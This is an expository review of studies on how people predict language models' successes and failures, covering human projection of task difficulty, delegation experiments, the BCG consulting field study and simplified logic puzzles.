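In the prediction experiment, 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen participant had solved a problem, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Each person tried to solve ten problems, which gave them their own impression of how hard each one was, and made an estimate for each. They received a small payment for accuracy.

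| | Estimates for a person | Estimates for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% | Roughly 80% |
| Hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% | Roughly 80% |
| Change per point of human difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 | About −0.1 |

Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's success rate was almost exactly right, but they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. As a result, their estimates explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, compared with 39% for predictions about people. Part of this gap arises because the researchers compared predictions about people with the share who solved each problem, but predictions about ChatGPT with a single success or failure, which is harder to predict.

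As difficulty rose, estimates of ChatGPT's success fell about half as steeply as estimates of a person's. Participants may have only partly assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, or they may have assumed it fully but thought ChatGPT was very good at mathematics. To compare these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the participants who made predictions about people. Their estimates fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same as the 0.32 for ChatGPT. This suggests that participants' high opinion of ChatGPT accounts for at least part of the gentler slope, and that they judged it much as they would judge a person who is good at mathematics.

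The same estimates would have fitted Bard better. Bard's accuracy fell by about 0.3 points per point of difficulty, so participants would have been nearly right about the slope but would have overestimated its overall accuracy. The experiment shows that people rely on how hard problems are for humans when predicting a chatbot's success, but how far this misleads them depends on the chatbot.

### The ability model behind human projection

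Dreyfuss and Raux explain these expectations with their ability model, in which each person or machine has a single level of ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Test designers use the same idea, known as item response theory, to estimate pupils' proficiency from their exam answers.

A common version sets the probability of success to 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Suppose someone thinks an agent's ability is equally likely to be 2 or 0, and then sees the agent attempt one item.

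| Difficulty of the item | Success rate with ability 2 | Success rate with ability 0 | Belief in high ability after a failure | Belief in high ability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 95% | 73% | 15% | 57% |
| 3 (hard) | 27% | 5% | 43% | 85% |

An agent with high ability fails the easy item 4.7% of the time, and one with low ability fails it 26.9% of the time. A failure on the easy item therefore lowers the probability that the agent has high ability from 50% to 4.7 / (4.7 + 26.9), or about 15%. Both agents usually fail the hard item (73.1% and 95.3% of the time), so a failure there lowers the probability only to about 43%. A success is more informative on the hard item than on the easy one.

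This pattern requires the strong agent's success rate, divided by the weak agent's, to rise with difficulty. In the example, it rises from 1.3 to 5.7. The same ratio for failure rates must also rise, and it goes from 0.18 to 0.77. Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but their conclusion follows from the corrected version.

The ability model is a reasonable way to judge people, but it goes wrong for AI when someone misjudges how difficult a task is for the AI. In the researchers' formula, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task for the AI is λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI), where λ, from 0 to 1, is the degree to which the person projects human difficulty onto the AI.

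Suppose, for example, that the AI fails an item with a difficulty of −1 for people but 3 for the AI. Someone who knows how hard the item is for the AI (λ = 0) lowers their belief in high ability from 50% to 43%. Someone who projects fully (λ = 1) lowers it to 15%. Someone with λ = 0.75 sees the item as having a difficulty of 0 and lowers it to 19%. Partial knowledge of what is hard for the AI therefore corrects only a small part of the mistake in this case.

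### How one result changed people's expectations

To test this part of the model, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem. Each participant then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised their estimate. As the model predicts, a success raised estimates more when the other problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy.

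Difficulty affected the estimate more after successes than after failures. After a success, the estimate rose about 13 percentage points more for a typical hard problem than for a typical easy one. After a failure, it fell only about 5 points more for a typical easy problem than for a typical hard one. In the worked example, these two gaps are equal, at 28 points each, so that version of the model does not explain why the observed gaps differ.

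Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also compare the two problems directly. The human generalization function (the rule by which people infer from one answer how a model will do on another question) would then depend on similarity between the problems as well as ability. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. For ChatGPT, the experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that people overreact to successes on hard problems than that they overreact to failures on easy ones.

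### Why the model predicts all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux also consider whether people correct these expectations when they can watch the AI at work. They model a manager who has easy and hard tasks and can give each type to people or to an AI. The manager knows how well people do but has to learn about the AI from its results. If ability is a single number, the AI must be either better than people at both types of task or worse at both. A manager who projects fully will therefore use AI for everything or for nothing.

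In the researchers' delegation experiment, people solved easy problems 78% of the time and hard ones 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of both types, so the best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

A manager who starts with this division will not keep it if they project fully. They see the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, far more than people do. On the logistic curve above, an agent with that success rate would solve about 96% of the easy problems, so the manager gives those to the AI too. The AI then solves only 66% of them, which lowers the manager's estimate of its ability, but not enough for them to take the easy problems back. The single level of ability that best fits both results implies success rates of about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones, both still higher than people's.

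Economists call a stable outcome of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The manager's choice is best given their belief, and no other belief within their mistaken model fits the results better. Not using AI is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never tries it never sees evidence against a low opinion of it.

The same reasoning can lead a manager to overuse or underuse the AI. With the logistic curve and equal numbers of easy and hard problems, a manager who projects fully will keep using the AI for everything if its success rates on the two types of problem add up to more than people's. In the experiment, the sums are 132 percentage points for the AI and 101 for people. The table applies this rule to an AI that is equally good at both types.

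| AI's success rate on both types | Best use of the AI | Use under full projection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | None | None |
| 23% to about 50% | Hard problems only | None (underuse) |
| About 51% to 78% | Hard problems only | Everything (overuse), or nothing if the manager never tries it |
| Above 78% | Everything | Everything, or nothing if the manager never tries it |

If the AI improves over time, this manager starts using it too late and then uses it for too much. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a more general version of this result that does not depend on the logistic curve.

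However, full projection is an extreme assumption. The manager in the model sees the AI solve 66% of the easy problems and still believes its true rate is about 90%. A real person who tracked the two types separately would probably notice the discrepancy.

### Sixty rounds of delegation

In the experiment, participants saw 60 problems, half easy and half hard, each with a blue or green border to show its type. For each problem, they chose a person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. Finally, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each type.

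Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less if the AI seemed less human. To test this, they gave one group an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and a typewriter effect for its sample answers. The instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. The other group used a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without human traits. The results below come from 117 people, split almost evenly between the groups.

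| | Human-like presentation | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| Made the best choice (AI for hard problems only) | 55% | 73% |
| Average estimate of the AI's success before the 60 rounds (easy / hard) | 89% / 79% | 75% / 63% |
| Average estimate of the AI's success after the 60 rounds (easy / hard) | 71% / 70% | 61% / 65% |

The difference in full adoption fits the prediction, and the researchers also found it in an earlier, larger sample of 309 people. The difference in best choices is less certain, because the larger sample showed no increase in best choices with the black box. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered predictions of both differences and planned for 150 to 160 people per group, which the larger sample matched.

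Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants misjudged which problems people found harder, and participants' estimates of human success support that explanation. They then ran the smaller sample with the labels "grade school" and "high school", and the increase appeared (p = 0.046). This result needs to be replicated because it was only just significant and came after a change to the design.

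It is also unclear whether the black box reduced projection or made people expect less of the AI. Raux's plan mentions that some participants in this group might suspect that the black box was an AI, so the neutral presentation seems to have hidden what the system was as well as its human-like traits. Initial estimates were much lower in this group, but the difference in full adoption remained about the same after the researchers adjusted for those estimates statistically.

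The average estimates do not clearly show less projection in the black-box group. Before the 60 rounds, both groups expected the AI to do better on easy problems, by 10 points in the Morgan group and 12 in the black-box group. Afterwards, the Morgan group's gap was only one point. On average, these participants had learned that the AI was about equally good at both types, although they slightly overestimated its success rate.

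Participants could also have overused Morgan because they slightly overestimated it, without assuming that problems hard for people are hard for it too. By the end, the Morgan group put the AI's success on easy problems at 71% and people's at 72%, so many participants may have seen little reason to prefer one over the other. The black-box group's estimates were 61% and 69%, which gave them a clearer reason to choose people.

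Other evidence favours the researchers' explanation. In the larger sample, participants who thought Morgan was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones, even after the 60 rounds. In the black-box group, this link was weaker from the start and had almost disappeared by the end. One would expect this if the human-like presentation encouraged people to think in terms of a single level of ability.

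On the final 20 problems, full adoption would have led to 13.2 correct answers on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best choice. Using no AI would have been a much larger mistake, with 10.1 correct answers. Dreyfuss and Raux deliberately chose success rates that made overuse likely, so the 34% is not an estimate of how common overuse is elsewhere.

### Unreasonable mistakes by a parenting chatbot

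The delegation experiment tested only overuse. Raux's plan included a possible second version to test whether people reject AI altogether, but Dreyfuss and Raux report results only for the first version. Their evidence for underuse comes from an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each user's question to one in a prepared set and shows an answer that the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually shows a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

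Some of these failures look more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install it is useless, but a person could conceivably misunderstand the question that way. Recommending a brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux selected pairs of real exchanges in which the user wanted the same information and parents rated both answers as equally unhelpful, but one misunderstanding as more reasonable.

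The researchers then showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful exchanges with the chatbot, Dewey, and two failures. Half the participants saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the less reasonable ones. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw the less reasonable failures. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of this group (about 6 people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15 people). The evidence about actual use is weak because these numbers are so small.

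The experiment is about similarity rather than difficulty, but the reasoning is the same. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem incompetent, but Dewey can make this mistake and still be right most of the time. It is less clear whether participants lost anything by avoiding Dewey, because the articles were a good free alternative.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had already found this reaction to easy failures in research on an older kind of automation. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid less on difficult trials if it had made mistakes on easy ones. The aid did not converse with them, so people can apply human standards of difficulty to machines other than chatbots. Dreyfuss and Raux also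 describe the opposite reaction, in which success on a hard task makes people trust a system too much on easy ones.

### A bias or a sensible default

Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether human projection is an error. A typical user knows little about how a chatbot works or what it was trained on, but has a lifetime's experience of what people find hard, so it may be entirely rational to start from that experience. Someone who judged the AI separately on each type of task would avoid the mistakes of projection, but would need many more observations before they could use the AI with confidence.

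The formula for λ expresses the same idea. Suppose a person starts by assuming that a task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans, then receives an unreliable hint about how hard it is for the AI. The less reliable the hint, the more weight they should give to human difficulty. If the variance of the hint is three times the variance of the starting assumption, that weight, λ, should be 0.75. Only about a quarter of the people who made predictions about ChatGPT in late 2023 had ever interacted with an AI, so they understandably relied heavily on what they knew about people.

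Projection is harder to defend if people keep doing it after seeing plenty of evidence against it. In the delegation experiment, the Morgan group's average estimates became almost flat after 60 rounds, which suggests that people can learn, but a third of the group still chose the AI for everything. Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning, with coloured labels for the two types of task and immediate, reliable feedback. Chatbot users have neither, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

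The prediction experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, and its results may not apply to newer models or more experienced users. Raux expected how the AI was presented to matter less for people who were very familiar with AI. GPT-4 already solved roughly 95% of the school problems, so repeating the experiment with a stronger model would require harder problems. Otherwise the model would make too few mistakes to show whether it fails more often on problems that people find harder.

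Developers could also try to make models fit people's expectations. Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, interviewed Raux, who suggests that training should account for how much each kind of mistake damages trust, as well as how often the model is right. If this led developers to remove errors on easy tasks, difficulty for humans would become a better guide to where a model fails. But training could also reduce the damage to trust by making the remaining errors look more reasonable, and therefore harder to notice.

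## Choosing tasks for a model after seeing some of its answers

In the delegation experiment, participants found out after every problem whether their choice had succeeded. Most people who use a language model at work see only a few of its answers before deciding what else to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that an evaluation should account for this decision, because people may give a more capable model tasks that it cannot do.

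### Accuracy on the questions people hand over

A benchmark usually measures a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how often people would give it to that particular model:

deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

Here t(x, f) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h(x | f) is the proportion of questions people give f that are x.

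The paper compares two hypothetical models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user realises this. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. The paper gives no scores, but if the second user assigns the three subjects in equal parts, that model will fail a third of its tasks, while the first will fail none if its user gives it only arithmetic.

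| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user hands over | Arithmetic only | All three subjects |
| Deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

The second model can do everything the first can, so it would score at least as well on any fixed benchmark. Its user understandably but wrongly assumes that because it can do multivariable calculus, it can also do single-variable calculus. This is human projection, since the assumption almost always holds for people, who learn single-variable calculus first, but not for this model.

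A user can be as well off, or better off, with a model that has a lower average. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. The second is more useful if wrong answers do less harm than that, and less useful if they do more.

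Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models, provided the stronger one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people give the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only one it gets right, the scores are 0% and 100%. The proof sets no limit on how badly people choose, so it doesn't show how often real choices have this effect. The researchers needed data on how people form their expectations to find that out.

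### How one answer changes expectations of another

The human generalization function is the rule people follow when they use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. It was measured with a survey on Prolific. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, 57 of them from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. The survey asked about hypothetical models, so respondents could not use anything they knew about a particular product.

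In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore collected the main data in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used more of those pairs. As a result, beliefs change far more often in the data than they would for random pairs. The dataset has 18,972 judgements, including a test set of 492 majority verdicts from at least eight people each.

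BERT could predict from the text of two questions whether a result on one would change people's beliefs about the other. Given one test pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%, or 69% when it also used whether both questions came from the same task. GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, scored 64%.

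The 81% is probably higher than it would be on randomly chosen pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the selection model had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it had rated least likely. Pairs in between would be harder to classify. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people revise their expectations at random.

People seem to consider difficulty, among other things, when they revise their expectations of a model. In one of the paper's examples, BERT predicts that a right answer to a basic question about colour will not change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer may well do so. One respondent explained a revision with the words "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". The ability model of Dreyfuss and Raux implies this pattern, since failure on an easy item is stronger evidence of low ability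 than success is of high ability. Wrong answers in general were also more likely to change beliefs, with an average predicted probability of 46%, compared with 32% for right answers. Vafa and colleagues warn that their interpretation of such examples does not hold for every pair of questions, and they did not measure how difficult respondents found the questions.

Difficulty helps to explain why some of the resulting expectations were wrong. When respondents saw a model correctly calculate the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could do a short sum with negative numbers. Llama-2 70B, the largest model in Meta's 2023 family, answered the economics question correctly but got the sum wrong. In another case, it kept track of which footballer was playing where, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. Difficulty cannot explain that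 mistake, because the two problems are about equally hard for a person.

A smaller survey used chemistry and logic questions and told respondents that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. Respondents predicted the later results better when the answers came from people. They could not have adjusted their reasoning to the source, so the same reasoning evidently worked better for predicting people than for predicting models. However, the human answers came from only 15 people.

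### Larger models when mistakes are costly

To compare these expectations with how real models perform, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models 500 pairs of questions. They used BERT, rather than a survey, to simulate how confident a person would be in a model on one question after seeing its result on the other.

The researchers' score adds a person's confidence on questions the model gets right to their doubt on questions it gets wrong. It multiplies the doubt by α, which is how bad it is to rely on a wrong answer relative to passing up a right one. A person with confidence b should use the model only if b ≥ α(1 − b), which simplifies to b ≥ α / (1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and values of 9, 19 and 99 give thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%. The researchers rescale the score to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

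| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
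| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score at the 50% threshold, where mistakes matter little, and the worst at the 99% threshold, where they matter a great deal. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4 leads Alpaca by 0.103 at 50% and trails it by only 0.013 at 99%. The table has no margins of error, so some of that deficit could be due to chance, although the three Llama-2 models also score lower at 99% as they get larger.

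The reversal also results partly from how the score works. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model's answers to the questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that the simulated person was roughly 62% confident about the questions GPT-4 missed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. In the simulation, models differ only in whether their first answer was right. GPT-4 gets more first answers right, which raises confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. Real users could be misled in the same way, but this would happen with any model that is usually right, even if its errors followed human difficulty fairly well.

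The table also doesn't report accuracy on the questions people would choose to give a model. Average confidence was around 60%, so someone who required 99% confidence would rarely use any of these models. The survey is therefore good evidence that people generalize from single answers in a consistent way, but weaker evidence that this makes large models worse in practice.

### A consulting case beyond GPT-4's ability

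*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on using a language model for real work. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. The title refers to an uneven boundary between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm, even though they look about equally hard to the people doing them. Ability that is high on some tasks and low on others that people would rank as no harder is also called jagged intelligence.

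Of the consultants, 385 developed a new shoe in 18 steps that the researchers knew GPT-4 could handle. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail. In each group, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write effective prompts.

In the business case, consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when the researchers gave it the instructions and all the material.

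| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating of correct recommendations (1 to 10) | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Rating of wrong recommendations (1 to 10) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

In the two AI groups combined, 65% of recommendations were correct, compared with 84% without AI. The abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the drop is 19 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms.

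The training did not help and may have made things worse. The trained group did 11 points worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It also finished sooner, which would fit with less checking. But on the shoe tasks, the trained group produced the best work, with an average quality of 5.9 out of 10, against 5.7 with GPT-4 alone and 4.4 without AI. The training materials explained how to get more out of the tool, and consultants who learned this may have been more willing to rely on it where they shouldn't have.

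For the ratings in the table, business students and consultants from outside the experiment judged how clear, coherent and persuasive the recommendations were, without knowing the right answer. The figures for the AI groups add the estimated effect of using AI, adjusted for the participants' backgrounds and earlier work, to the average without AI. By these estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 were on average more persuasive than correct ones written without it, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong ones.

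Comparing the wrong recommendations requires some caution, because the consultants who made them with AI probably differ in ability from those who made them without it. Only about 20 consultants were wrong without AI, and they were probably among the weaker ones at this kind of case. The 85 or so who were wrong with AI must include many who would have been right without it, and who might have written better reports anyway.

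### Perceived difficulty in the two studies

Neither study asked people how hard they found each task. In the consulting experiment, the researchers designed the shoe tasks and the business case to be of comparable complexity, and senior people at the firm helped to write both. This is a reasonable basis for saying the tasks look equally hard, but it is the designers' judgement, not a measurement. Consultants working without AI had an 84% success rate on the business case, so it was fairly easy for them. There is no matching figure for the shoe tasks, which have no single correct answer.

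The experiment is therefore one clear case in which a task's ease for people was a bad guide to the model's performance. It cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers tested and adjusted the task until GPT-4 failed. They acknowledge that relying on a single such task is a limitation, and that a newer model may be able to do tasks that an older one could not. They used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023.

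It is also unclear whether the consultants misjudged GPT-4 in advance or failed to check what it wrote. They were free to ignore the tool, and nobody asked them to predict its success. A consultant could have had doubts about using GPT-4 on the case and then found its answer convincing, much as participants in study S2 accepted wrong answers to questions they knew were difficult. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their expectations before they saw the answer. But their setting was more artificial, because respondents saw a single result and had nothing at stake in their estimates.

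The survey covers 79 tasks and finds that people generalize from most results to only a few other questions. They seem to reason from difficulty mainly when they already see two questions as related. A consultant impressed by GPT-4's ideas for a shoe might not draw any conclusion about its skill at brand analysis, but someone who thinks of both as "consulting work" probably would.

### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

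If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for a model, its errors on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on it more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with an AI tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. In the study, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, each with three to seven boxes. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

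Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The kind of error made little difference. Participants who saw failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw failures on complex ones bid $0.25 (p = 0.16). The researchers had predicted a larger gap, based partly on earlier work by Raux and Dreyfuss.

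This is weaker evidence against human projection than it may appear. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to three cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by about three cents. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them in general slightly more (p = 0.036). An average bid can also hide what people have learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average would hardly change.

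Anthis and colleagues suggest that the important factor is how easily people can see the pattern of a tool's errors. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then read a summary of the results, so even an unexpected pattern was easy to spot. The researchers compare this with a calculator, which is very good at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation but doesn't confuse people. A chatbot's failures are more scattered, and users don't see them in order of difficulty.

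### Practice with and without feedback

Users might still learn a model's limits through practice, but this seems to depend on finding out the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments using 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. Students in an earlier trial had got only 47% of these right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

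The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always defended the correct answer for some participants and the wrong answer for others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on the model.

| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
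| Participants did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants relied no less on a model that had answered four out of four questions wrong. The researchers interpret the two figures in the bottom row as showing that the models were equally persuasive, not that people preferred the worse one. Participants had also been confident about the questions in those four conversations, so the model often contradicted something they felt sure of. With feedback, reliance started high and fell as participants learned of the errors, so good results mostly preserved trust rather than building it.

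The experiments test whether people learn to distrust a model altogether, which is simpler than learning where it fails. A model that is always wrong is also unlike any commercial chatbot. But if people can miss a pattern that simple, they are unlikely to discover unaided that a model is unreliable on, for example, single-variable calculus. The consultants had even less chance to learn, because they did their practice case without AI and so had not seen how GPT-4 did on a similar problem.

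### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to find a model's weak spots in advance and teach people about them. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on MMLU questions, but the lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

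One reason may be the choice of measure. A person can learn that a model is bad at some kind of question and still be unable to answer it without help, so their own accuracy stays the same even though their judgement of the model has improved. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. Their 20 participants made this choice for 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then chose again for the same 20. Eighteen made better judgements about the model the second time, and the average improvement was large.

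The gains were uneven. On elementary mathematics, the share of correct judgements rose from 60% to 92%. People often expect a model to succeed in this subject because the questions are simple, so the lesson corrected the kind of mistake that perceived difficulty encourages. But the share fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions they did not fit, and a warning about a topic helps only if people can recognise that topic.

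The study was small and had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit on Prolific, but many people in a pilot misunderstood the task or did not take it seriously. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than the others, which suggests that the lessons could help a wider public if someone can find a way to deliver them.

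The lessons also have to be accurate. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic methods for describing a model's weak spots and compared the descriptions with known weak spots. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), the method that Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25. Showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored close to 4 for some models. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study may therefore have learned rules that were partly wrong.

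As models improve, there may be fewer weak spots to teach people about. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so someone who had learned to recognise it perfectly would still have had no warning of the other 89%. A lower cut-off would have picked out more skills, but each warning would then have steered people away from more right answers.

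## Simplified puzzles and the car-wash question

A list of a model's weak topics cannot help people predict errors that depend on a question's wording. Some questions are trivial for people but closely resemble a harder or more common question with a different answer, and language models often give the answer to that other question. Researchers have studied this with famous puzzles that they made trivial, and with a car-wash question that spread online in February 2026.

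### Long but simple tasks

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind and Princeton University tested models from 2024 and 2025 on problems they considered easy for people. They first wrote programs that randomly generate an almost unlimited number of problems. These involve counting words or letters in a paragraph, evaluating logical formulas, working out how many apples people have after a series of exchanges, and planning a trip between cities within a budget.

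Settings in the programs make a problem longer while keeping the reasoning much the same. In one logic task, the program builds a formula as a branching tree, and a deeper tree gives a longer formula. The model picks which of four sets of true and false values makes the formula true, so guessing would score 25%. With up to 16 variables, o1 scored 100% at a depth of four, 73% at eight and 35% at twelve. The newer o3 scored 100%, 93% and 45% at the same depths.

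Malek and colleagues describe the longer problems as more tedious rather than more difficult, and one of their explanations is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any slip spoils the answer, it will get through ten steps without error about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. People also make slips in long calculations, so the longest formulas probably have a high human difficulty, although the researchers did not give the problems to people. These results therefore do not conflict much with the finding that accuracy falls as human difficulty rises.

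### Turning known puzzles into trivial ones

The same paper introduces Unpuzzles, a better test of whether models fail on tasks people find easy. It contains 97 well-known logic puzzles from the internet, each with a simplified version. The researchers changed only as much of the text as they needed to make the answer obvious.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, but it takes some mathematics to see why. The three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by three. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so the remainders always differ. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same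 remainder.

The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all 30 turn maroon.

Another original puzzle has 100 people walking past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 open. The simplified version stops after the second person, so 50 are open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both.

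Four people marked the models' final answers to the full set, with these results:

| Model | Original puzzles | Simplified puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |
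| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |

Every model did worse on the simplified puzzles, by between 13 and 62 percentage points. (The paper's text gives smaller gaps than its table.) Four reasoning models did best on both versions, but even they missed at least a quarter of the simplified puzzles.

This is an extreme case of jagged intelligence, because the easier task is worded almost the same as the harder one. It can also mislead people who generalize from one answer to another. Someone who had watched GPT-4o solve the original puzzles would probably have expected it to solve the simplified ones too.

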